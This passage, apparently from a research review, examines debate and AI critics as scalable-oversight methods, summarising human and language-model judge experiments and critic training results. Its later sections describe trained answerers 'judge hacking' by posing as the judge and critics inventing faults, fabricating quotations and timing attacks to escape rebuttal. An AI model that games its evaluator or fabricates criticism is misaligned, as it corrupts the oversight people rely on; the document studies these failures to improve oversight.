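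A debate can also look more successful than it should because the dishonest side argues badly. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to have people with no programming experience decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. A full study would mostly have shown how people respond to weak arguments for wrong answers.

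### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who start with opinions, unlike judges who are asked about a story they can't see. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, they recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had labelled true or false using scientific papers. They gave a first verdict, talked for three rounds either with one GPT-4o consultant or with two GPT-4o debaters, and gave a final verdict. In both versions, participants could question the models, which had reference sources to cite.

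Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debate sessions and went from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancy sessions. The advantage of debate came mainly from participants with mainstream beliefs, who were right 71.1% of the time after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Among sceptical participants, the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In 140 of the consultancy sessions, the participant's first verdict was right and a single unopposed model argued against it. This is similar to a critic presenting a hallucinated critique. Participants kept the right verdict in only 49.3% of these sessions.

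The published percentages also show how much an opponent helps, at least for participants with mainstream beliefs. For consultancy, the table includes only sessions in which the consultant argued against the first verdict, because in a debate one side always argues against it.

| | Right at first, wrong at the end | Wrong at first, right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing against the first verdict | 61% | 78% |
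| Two debaters | 13% | 43% |

With a second debater, people accepted fewer true arguments as well as fewer false ones, so the change is partly a scepticism effect. But acceptance of false arguments fell more, which widened the gap between the columns from 17 points to 30, a gain in sensitivity. Opposing experts have rarely produced such a gain in jurors' verdicts. The figures for the consultant come from only 76 and 40 sessions, and each person took part in several, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

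Debate also improved people's confidence ratings, but not enough to make them very useful. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the person is right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the baseline.

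### An easy baseline

Consultancy did badly partly because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer about half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to this comparison, and the COVID-19 results show how much it matters. Participants were right in 84% of the sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of those with a wrong one. If the consultant is right in a share *r* of cases, and people respond in the same way, their accuracy will be

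*r* × 84% + (1 − *r*) × 37%.

Judge accuracy with a consultant comes to about 60% when the consultant is right half the time. It reaches 70%, the same as with debate, when the consultant is right about 70% of the time, and 79% when the consultant is right 90% of the time. Someone who wants correct answers from a mostly reliable model may therefore do better with a consultant than with a debate.

Assigned consultancy makes more sense as a worst case of training, which is how Michael and colleagues intended it. Some of debate's advantage also remains in a fairer comparison. When Kenton and colleagues let the models choose which answer to defend, judges still accepted a wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy.

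### Debates about unfamiliar science

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. They wrote ten pairs of statements for each topic, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government funded research into such flights and then gave up because they were not viable.

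Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. They wrote each round's arguments at the same time, so neither could respond to the other within the round. In the aircraft debate, the honest debater cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. In the same round, its opponent argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

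The study had 507 participants, who chose a statement before and after the debate and could not look anything up. One group read a debate, while another talked to a single consultant assigned to the true or the false statement. Two more groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it, either with other people or with two language models. For these two groups, the table shows accuracy before the discussion. The last row combines the three debate groups.

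| | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, later discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 | 21 |
| Debate, later discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 | 18 |
| All debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 25 | 58 |

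Carro and colleagues' main result, the rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, is statistically significant. Consultancy did not significantly change accuracy, but it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it less, from 58 to 68.

### How much of the gain is a return to 50%?

The main debate group began below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. If the debates had only confused everyone into guessing at random, accuracy would still have risen by 8.7 points, over half of the actual gain. The final 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, because with 92 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%.

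However, people in the debate group abandoned wrong answers more readily than right ones, which we wouldn't expect if they were guessing afresh. Of the 38 who began with the right answer, 4 gave it up (11%), while 19 of the 54 who began with the wrong one corrected it (35%). In the consultancy group, the corresponding rates were 44% and 41%, so people there changed their minds more often but were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

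The two groups that went on to a discussion provide a further check, because both began near 50% accuracy and so were not recovering from a low start. One gained 11 points and the other 4. Across all three debate groups, accuracy rose by about 10 points to 58.6%, with a confidence interval from about 53% to 64%. Debate therefore seems to improve accuracy, but by closer to 10 points than 16.

It is less certain that debate beat consultancy. The final accuracies differ by about 10 points, but with only 80 people in the consultancy group, this could be due to chance. The groups also differed in ways other than the presence of an opponent. People in the consultancy group questioned their adviser, while those in the debate groups only read a transcript. Average pay also differed, at £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate group.

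Carro and colleagues also asked what people believed about the general topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the main debate group, the share who chose the correct statement rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with a false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with a true one. People with a false belief improved more because they had more mistakes to correct. Among both, about a third of those who had chosen the wrong statement switched to the right one (36% and 33%). Most people with a false general belief still chose the wrong statement after the debate.

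Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests that what they had learned carried over, but the confidence interval (49% to 67%) includes 50%.

These debates differ from an exchange about a hallucinated critique. The researchers told each debater to keep its arguments consistent with a general position, so the dishonest one often had to deny a fact as large as the existence of working supersonic airliners. An invented bug is a much smaller false claim, and a critic can surround it with true ones. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

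Language models responded to the debates differently from people. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate. This drop could also be due to chance, but the model showed no sign of the improvement seen in people with false beliefs. Experiments with a language model as the judge may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond.

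### Panels of judges

A debater can win by exploiting a judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found that a change of style can shift people's verdicts even when both sides speak, and Kenton and colleagues expect trained debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this tension between persuading and being right by having the models work through their disagreement together. Another option is to keep the debate but add more judges.

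After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 panels of three and worked out how each panel would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The last figure is the highest accuracy of any arrangement in the human experiments, but weighting added only two correct panels.

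The gain of more than 19 points is also less impressive than it looks, because majority voting magnifies a change that crosses 50%. If each judge is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

When three judges vote independently, the majority is right 43% of the time if each judge is right 45% of the time, and 62% of the time if each is right 58% of the time. A gain of 13 points for individuals thus becomes a gain of 19 points for panels. The individuals in these panels did gain 13 points, so the panels' extra improvement is about what majority voting alone would produce.

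People who discussed the debate with each other did not become more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed it with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this increase could be due to chance.

The researchers also set up panels of only language models, giving some members a true general belief to start from and others a false one. For panels that did not have to agree, the table shows how often a judge in the minority after the debate changed sides during the discussion.

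| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who were won over |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct judges gave in more often than wrong ones, even though the correct judges in panels of three had been slightly more confident. Requiring agreement lowered the accuracy of uniform panels of three from 49.0% to 44.0%. Varied panels showed the opposite pattern, although the difference between uniform and varied panels was statistically clear only with seven judges.

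The varied panels mixed different models and gave each judge a different personal background, so either could explain why variety helped. The judges with false beliefs may have stuck more firmly to their instructions than the others, in which case the uniform panels' results are weak evidence about whether falsehoods are more persuasive. Nobody has shown that panels of people behave the same way.

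Voudouris, Witte and Akata made a theoretical case for diverse juries earlier in 2026. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, a dishonest debater can win if judges make systematic errors, and a larger panel doesn't help if its members share the same bias. If a false claim fools 60% of similar judges, it will fool the majority of a three-member panel 65% of the time and of a seven-member panel 71%, even if the judges decide independently.

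A panel of different types of judge is harder to mislead when each type has different blind spots. Suppose there are three types of judge and three kinds of false claim, and each kind of claim fools one type of judge 70% of the time and the other two types 20% of the time. If all three judges on a panel are the same type, a debater can choose the claim that most often fools that type and will mislead the majority 78% of the time. If the panel has one judge of each type, any of the three claims will mislead the majority only 26% of the time.

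Voudouris and colleagues think a jury should be tested against the most damaging claims a debater could find. The debates about unfamiliar science were an easier test, because the dishonest debater had to defend a false statement the researchers had written and could not look for one the judges were especially likely to believe.

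## Whether the judge checks a criticism or takes it on trust

Even a varied panel can go wrong if its members all take the critic's word for something they could have checked. Judges can treat a criticism as testimony and believe in the fault because the critic reports it, or they can treat it as a pointer to where to look or what to test and believe only what they find.

The critic of the name program gave testimony, and its claim that the names *may* come back scrambled was too vague to test. Suppose a developer instead required the critic to name an input, the correct output and the wrong output that the program produces. The critic would have to write something like this:

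```
input:            ["Zoe", "Adam", "Zoe"]
correct output:   ["Zoe", "Adam"]
program returns:  ["Adam", "Zoe"]
```

The rater runs the program, gets Zoe followed by Adam, and can reject the criticism without knowing anything about sets, however sure the critic sounds. If the program had returned the names from the set, a few runs would probably have shown them in the wrong order.

A test run shows what a program does, but the rater still has to know what it should do. Elasky and colleagues found many tasks where this was unclear in BigCodeBench, a widely used collection of programming tasks with automatic tests. One task required a value for each day in a range, including the first and last days. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten values, but the test accepted only nine, so a critic could truthfully report that a correct program fails the test.

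### Adding a critic to a weaker judge

In their main experiment, Elasky and colleagues tested whether language-model judges use criticisms well, using 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out from a few examples how one grid turns into another. A stronger model wrote an answer, a second copy of it acted as the critic, and a weaker model judged the answer. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and then the answerer and critic both made further speeches. In the comparison condition, the answerer defended its answer without a critic, as in open consultancy. The judge always saw the task and the full answer, but it had to reason through programs because it couldn't run them.

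The researchers scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles sound and faulty answers. For each kind of answer,

F1 = 2 × correct verdicts on that kind ÷ (2 × correct verdicts on that kind + all wrong verdicts),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The unaided judge in this report's first table accepted 72 sound answers, rejected 8 faulty ones and made 20 errors. That gives 0.88 for sound answers and 0.44 for faulty ones, so the judge's macro-F1 is 0.66. A judge who accepted all 100 answers would score only 0.44, because the F1 for faulty answers would be zero.

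The table shows how many points (hundredths) of macro-F1 the critic added, and how often the judge did its own checking, such as tracing the code, when it reached a correct verdict. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts for such checking, and the researchers have not had people confirm its labels.

| Answerer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
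|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two results are not. In the three successful pairings, the critic mostly helped by reducing how often the judge accepted faulty answers. Wrongly accepted answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all answers, while wrongly rejected ones changed by less than 3 points. The drop is larger as a share of faulty answers alone. With the larger Qwen models, the judge accepted roughly 61% of faulty answers without the critic and 33% with it.

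Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge alone, and the judge checked less after receiving a criticism. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which mattered more. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, and five pairings are too few to rule out other explanations.

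Another test supports the first condition. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model, the judge's score without a critic rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its score with one barely changed, so the critic's contribution fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The original judge also did better without a critic when given a simpler prompt, which reduced the critic's contribution to 7.3 points. The researchers consider 7.3 the safer estimate for this pairing.

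### Checks that are not real checks

One of the failures shows that even a good pointer can be wasted. In a problem called "Blocked Points", the answerer submitted this program:

```
m = 1
while m < n: m <<= 1
print(4 * m)
```

When *n* is 0, the right answer is 1 but the program prints 4. The critic named this input, although it wrongly predicted that the program would print 0. The gpt-oss judge then made a table of test cases, in which it incorrectly wrote that the program has a special rule for zero and prints 1. It accepted the program with 99% confidence. Running three lines of code would have shown that the critic was right about the bug but wrong about the output.

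Judges also invented faults. In another problem, the answerer and critic both correctly accepted a program, but the Qwen judge rejected it because it might write to position −1 of a list, which in Python means the last item. The line just above the write prevents this. The judge's instructions were to trace the code itself, and the researchers suspect that such instructions made it more likely to invent counterexamples.

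The critics objected to sound answers in about 1% to 2% of the puzzles and 3% to 11% of the programming problems. The published figures imply that 15% to 33% of the critics' objections to programs were to sound programs. In one case, the critic worked through a correct program step by step but left out a line that reduces a counter, and concluded that the program prints −1 instead of 3. When the answerer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same faulty steps. Elasky and colleagues think invented faults are rarer in the puzzles because a false rule clashes with the worked examples, whereas a false account of a program looks plausible to anyone who doesn't run it.

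This critic had also given an input and a predicted output, as the rule for pointers would require. So a critic can follow the format and still invent faults, but the format lets a rater with a computer expose them in seconds.

### Whether replies help the judge

The answerers' replies did not raise the judges' scores, although a reply should be most useful when the critic has invented a fault. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of answers whether they read the whole exchange or only the answer and the critic's first comment. With the larger Qwen models, false alarms made up 3.4% of verdicts either way.

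The later speeches did change the weakest pairing's verdicts. False alarms fell from 11.4% of verdicts to 7.5%, but misses rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. The exchange made this judge more likely to accept any answer, without making it better at telling sound answers from faulty ones. Replies might still be useful in training, but this experiment did not test that.

### Objections to the experiment

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a forum post about the same work, added mathematics problems and reported gains in five of eight pairings. One of the new gains, for the gpt-oss judge on mathematics, only made up for the harm done by the answerer's one-sided defence. That judge scored 0.682 when the answerer defended its answer alone and 0.746 with a full debate, but 0.750 when it saw only the answer.

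The post also casts doubt on how well the judges checked the critics' claims. On one set of problems, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall (a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of what the judges did was "just rubber stamping". This is hard to reconcile with the 98% rate of checking in the table, though that rate covers only correct verdicts. The drop in recall may also be partly due to difficulty, since the critic tends to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge would do worse anyway. Most of the critic's errors were missed faults, so the drop doesn't directly measure how often the judge believed an invented one.

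A commenter objected that macro-F1 rewards judges who accept and reject in more equal numbers, even if they are guessing. The researchers replied that plain accuracy rose by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 points in the three successful pairings. They also calculated that random guessing at the Qwen judge's two acceptance rates would produce a gain of only about one point.

The same commenter complained that the set-up was not really adversarial, since the critic was free to agree. The researchers accept this. Their results therefore concern a critic's honest mistakes and provide little evidence about a critic that deliberately misleads the judge. Another commenter pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same model family and might share blind spots. The researchers think this is likely and plan to test critics and judges from different families.

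It is also unclear how far the results apply to people. The first condition may be easy to meet with human raters, since CriticGPT already caught far more planted bugs than experienced contractors did. The second is more doubtful. People can run a program, which these judges couldn't, but they also get tired and may have a financial reason to hurry. Sah and colleagues also found that people tend to check less when an adviser sounds sure.

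### Experts paid to mislead

In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) tested what happens when people can't tell which adviser to trust. They gave students two-choice mathematics problems, with 60 seconds for each. Students gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a problem blank. Before each problem, two other students acted as advisers, who saw the solution and told the rest which answer to choose. One adviser earned money for every student who answered correctly, and the other for every student who answered incorrectly. The students knew the advisers were paid this way, but not which adviser was which.

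In some groups, experts paid a fine for lying. In others, the experimenter checked their statements, always or half the time, and silently replaced any lie with the truth. In two other groups, the experts exchanged reasons in writing. The table shows estimated average earnings per problem. For a student who answers every problem, each cent above zero corresponds to one percentage point above 50% accuracy.

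| Condition | Weaker half of students | All students, hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9¢ | 2¢ |
| Two opposed experts | 7¢ | 13¢ |
| $1 fine for a lie | 28¢ | 36¢ |
| $15 fine for a lie | 35¢ | 40¢ |
| Statements always checked, no fine | 26¢ | 38¢ |
| Checked half the time, no fine | 32¢ | −9¢ |
| Checked half the time, $1 fine if caught | 20¢ | 43¢ |
| Checked half the time, $2 fine if caught | 29¢ | 14¢ |
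| Experts exchanged reasons freely | 27¢ | 12¢ |

Having the experts oppose each other did not by itself help the weaker students, but fining them for lying did. Even the $1 fine worked well, although an expert could earn up to $5.50 by fooling everyone. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008), an earlier report on these experiments, found that fines made the experts more truthful, while checking without a fine had no significant effect on them. Fining a lie requires someone who knows the truth, but not every lie has to be fined, so a developer could check a random sample of an AI critic's claims and penalise the false ones.

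When the experts exchanged reasons, by contrast, the one who profited from wrong answers always lied and the other always told the truth, so students always faced two conflicting accounts. Their decisions still improved, presumably because some could follow the reasoning and see which side had made a mistake. They gained much less on hard problems. The researchers suspect that most students couldn't follow the arguments there or that the experts fell back on accusing each other of lying.

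The loss of 9 cents on hard problems is weak evidence that occasional checking can be worse than no expert advice at all. If the experimenter had checked a pair of statements, both would be true and would agree, so students could tell that conflicting statements had not been checked. It is therefore unclear why checking would have misled anyone. The groups also answered different sets of problems, and the estimates for hard problems vary erratically, falling from 43 to 14 cents when the fine rises from $1 to $2.

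### When a few checks do harm

There is a stronger theoretical reason why limited checking could make a debate worse. Suppose a rater has time to verify only one statement in the dispute about the name program. If the rater confirms that Python sets are unordered, they will trust the critic more, even though sets are unordered whether or not the program has a bug.

A check can also count unfairly against the honest side. For example, the answerer might reply that the program uses the set only for fast lookups. An assistant that checks whether the code supports this statement might answer "no", because nothing in the code mentions speed. The rater could then reject the whole reply over a detail that doesn't matter.

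We can work out when one check is worth having. Let *b* be the judge's accuracy from reading the arguments alone, and *q* the chance that the judge checks the statement that decides the dispute. Assume that this check always leads to the right verdict, and that checking anything else lowers accuracy to *m*. The check helps on average when

*q* > (*b* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*).

If *b* is 80% and *m* is 70%, the judge must pick the decisive statement more than a third of the time for checking to help. If *b* is 95% and *m* is still 70%, the threshold rises to 83%. Limited checking is therefore most likely to hurt judges who already do well, who choose their checks badly, or who get yes-or-no answers that ignore context. The problem disappears when the judge has enough checks to cover every important statement. A developer could also ask each side to name the one fact that would change the verdict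 and have the judge check that first.

### Telling the judge how often the critic is wrong

A judge who can't check a criticism could still be told the critic's record. *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2019) tested the effect of such information on a nationally representative sample of American adults, who considered a criminal case in which a fingerprint examiner reported a match. Some learned how well the examiner had done on a proficiency test. The worse the result, the less weight they gave the match, and this affected how guilty they thought the defendant was. People told nothing about the test gave the match about as much weight as those told the examiner was highly proficient.

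If people treat AI critics the same way, they will trust a critic more when they aren't told about its errors. But giving them a single score may not be enough. Mitchell and Garrett's participants treated the examiner's false matches and missed matches alike, although only false matches cast direct doubt on a reported match.

Suppose two critics each review 100 sound and 100 faulty answers, and both are right 90% of the time. The first misses 20 faults and invents none, so all its criticisms are true. The second finds every fault but also criticises 20 sound answers, so one in six of its criticisms is false. A judge needs to know what share of a critic's criticisms are false, preferably for each kind of comment, rather than how often the critic is right overall. In Anthropic's early report on curl, for example, the errors were concentrated among the supposed vulnerabilities.

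### Answering before reading the criticism

Developers could also ask raters to record a verdict before they see the critic's comments. This would at least show how often the critic changes their minds, which the CriticGPT recheck of "flawless" answers could not show. It might also make raters examine the answer more closely.

But giving an initial verdict is not much protection by itself. Participants in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Sah and colleagues all answered first, yet many still gave way to a lone consultant or a confident adviser. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so people might have been easier to mislead without the initial answer.

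### What the rules cost

Giving a language-model judge a single critique is cheap. Elasky and colleagues estimate that, with the larger Qwen models, judging an answer costs 1.6 cents without a critique, 2.1 cents with one and 5.9 cents with a full debate, excluding the cost of writing the answer. The full debate also took three times as long. They suggest first testing whether the critic is better than the judge on a small set of answers with known verdicts.

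For human raters, the main burden is time. Giving a verdict before reading the criticism takes as long as rating without help, and a rater who becomes attached to that verdict may dismiss true criticisms as well as false ones. Publishing a critic's error rate takes raters almost no time, but someone has to build the test, and a poor score may lead raters to ignore real faults. Penalizing the critic for false claims requires someone to check a sample of them, and the critic may leave out real faults it is unsure of.

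Requiring a working test for every criticism has a similar drawback, because some real faults are hard to reproduce. For example, a program may fail only when two users act at the same moment. The table covers 1,000 answers judged with the earlier critic, which flags 80% of faulty answers and 15% of sound ones. Its figures rest on three assumptions: a test exposes every invented fault, 30% of the real faults the critic finds can't be shown by a test, and each test takes two minutes.

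| | 10% of answers faulty | 50% of answers faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the judge always defers | 155 | 175 |
| Errors if the judge requires a working test | 44 | 220 |
| Time spent on tests | about 7 hours | about 16 hours |

The rule removes 135 false alarms and adds 24 misses when faults are rare, but it removes 75 false alarms and adds 120 misses when half the answers are faulty. If both errors are equally harmful, the rule reduces total harm only when it removes more false alarms than it adds misses. A developer could reduce the misses by sending untestable criticisms to a specialist, though this would take up the specialist's time.

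## What happens when the critic is trained to convince the judge

A critic that mistakenly flags 15% of sound answers may keep doing so at the same rate, but if developers train it on the judge's verdicts, it can get better at misleading the judge, because training reinforces any criticism the judge believes. Kenton and colleagues used a reward based on the judge's verdicts. They asked a language-model judge eight separate times whether an answer was right. The answerer earned *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earned 1 − *r*. Here is how four rounds might turn out, with invented votes.

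| Answer | Critic's comment | Votes to approve | Answerer earns | Critic earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees with it | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Nitpick | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Right | Invented fault | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Real fault | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The critic gets the same reward for convincing judges of an invented fault as for convincing them of a real one. It gets no reward for agreeing with a right answer, although an honest critic should agree. A nitpick that changes one judge's vote brings a small reward, even when the majority still reaches the right verdict.

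An honest critic's reward is limited by how often the answerer is wrong. If 5% of answers are wrong, a critic that is always honest and always believed gets an average reward of 0.05, and it can get more only by convincing the judge that right answers are wrong. The incentive to invent faults therefore grows as the answerer improves.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie. After training, they keep only the answerer's first response from each debate, so their concern is whether the answerer learns to be right. It can learn this as long as right answers get more reward than wrong ones. The next table uses invented approval rates for 50 right and 50 wrong answers.

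| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Gain from being right | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, and the answerer fools the judge | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.25 |
| Critic reports both real and invented faults | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 0.44 |
| Critic wins almost every time | 4% | 2% | 2 points | 0.06 |

In the second row, the critic persuades the judge to reject half the right answers. The answerer still gains more from being right than it would without a critic, because the judge rejects wrong answers even more often. In the third row, the answerer loses whether it is right or wrong, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

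The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues use to track the judge's accuracy. For the second row, it is (25 × 45 − 5 × 25) ÷ √(30 × 70 × 50 × 50), or 0.44. The coefficient is low when the judge approves nearly everything or rejects nearly everything, so it can reveal either an answerer or a critic that fools the judge.

The argument for tolerating a dishonest critic holds only if nobody uses the critic afterwards. If a developer gave it to human raters, the raters would be reading criticisms from a model that had been trained to make even false criticisms convincing.

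### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both answerer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself, slightly more than the larger model could at the start, but the larger model soon overtook it.

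The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The researchers used the known answers to measure accuracy but not to train the debaters. In the first arrangement, the judge saw only the answerer's solution. In the second, it also saw a criticism, and in the third, the answerer replied to the criticism before the judge voted. For comparison, the researchers trained the answerer directly on the answer key.

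Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the answerer's accuracy peaked and then fell. The answerer had learned judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval without being right. For example, less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that posed as a comment from the judge or an opponent. The judge's assessments became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

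With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the answerer's accuracy held near its peak. The peak was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with the answer key as the reward. The critic thus recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. Although 45% may sound like a lot, the gain was only two percentage points. The researchers care more that accuracy lasted. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

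Slower learning may explain part of the delay in judge hacking. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the answerer's solutions. The comparison also uses only three training runs without a critic and four with one.

It made surprisingly little difference whether the critic's prompt asked it to be fair or to attack. Early in training, the critic often conceded that an answer was right, but by the end it rarely did with either prompt. It correctly pointed out steps that the answerer had skipped, but it also nitpicked the wording of the problems, asking, for instance, whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints seldom won a majority of the votes, but they sometimes won a few, and the critic was rewarded for those too.

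### Word limits and rebuttals

Kenton and colleagues got these results only after limiting the length of the criticisms. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost all problems. The answerer's accuracy then collapsed, as we would expect when right answers get hardly more reward than wrong ones.

The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on what the critic showed the judge, and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded them. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits kept training stable, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

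Such a limit also restricts honest criticism. A critic can report a wrong multiplication in one sentence, but it may need several paragraphs to show that a long proof relies on an assumption that fails in one case. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but think a critic trained this way will probably hack the judge unless developers restrict it in some way.

They also tested whether a reply from the answerer helps. It made no difference with the ordinary judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than fifty words. The critic bluffed much more against this weaker judge. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the answerer of misreading the problem, and easily swayed the judge.

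A reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable with a criticism and a reply, less reliable with a criticism alone, and least reliable with neither. With both, the answerer became nearly as accurate as it had with the ordinary judge and a critic. This result is more hopeful than the one Elasky and colleagues got when they added replies without training anyone. But the answerer also learned to use capital letters and accuse its opponent, even as the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

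In one variation, the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted them as real. The answerer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. This supports the researchers' view that a lying critic can help train a good answerer, but it also shows that the answerer's accuracy is not evidence that the critic is honest.

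### Why similar experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues compare their study with a similar one that another team published in 2026. There, too, a model debated mathematics problems before a weaker language-model judge, and its answers became more accurate. But the critic learned to attack every answer in harsh, emphatic terms, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. When the critic could speak twice, it learned to agree with the answer at first and attack it in the final speech, when the answerer could no longer reply.

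This looks like the second row of the table of approval rates, in which the answerer keeps learning while the verdicts on right answers get worse. Several differences may explain why the judge held up better in Google DeepMind's experiment. The other team used an easier set of problems, most of which its model could already solve, so an honest critic could gain little reward. The team made the model less capable by capping each piece of text at 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words. That kept its reasoning short but still allowed criticisms several times longer than Google DeepMind's limit. Google DeepMind's debaters were also more capable and could reason at length before speaking.

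Neither team varied all these factors separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. The evidence is most direct for the word limit, because Google DeepMind's critic also overwhelmed the judge when its length wasn't limited.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment also questioned whether the critic needs to be trained at all. It used a substitute for training that takes less compute, called best-of-N, in which a model writes several answers to a question and the judge picks its favourite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each of 28 questions, 50 criticisms of each answer and 20 replies to each criticism. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the answerer, the critic or both were optimised more strongly for a weaker judge's approval.

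Choosing the judge's favourite answers to programming problems raised approval but lowered accuracy, much as training without a critic did at Google DeepMind. Adding a single criticism removed this effect, but choosing the criticisms that most convinced the judge barely improved the answerer's accuracy. Replies helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

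One published example shows what such a choice can reward. A program had to calculate how many moves a random walker needs, on average, to visit every point on a branching path. In one case, the walker starts midway between two points, and the program gives 6. A weak criticism also gave 6 and reported no error in this case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger criticism gave 4 as the correct number, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

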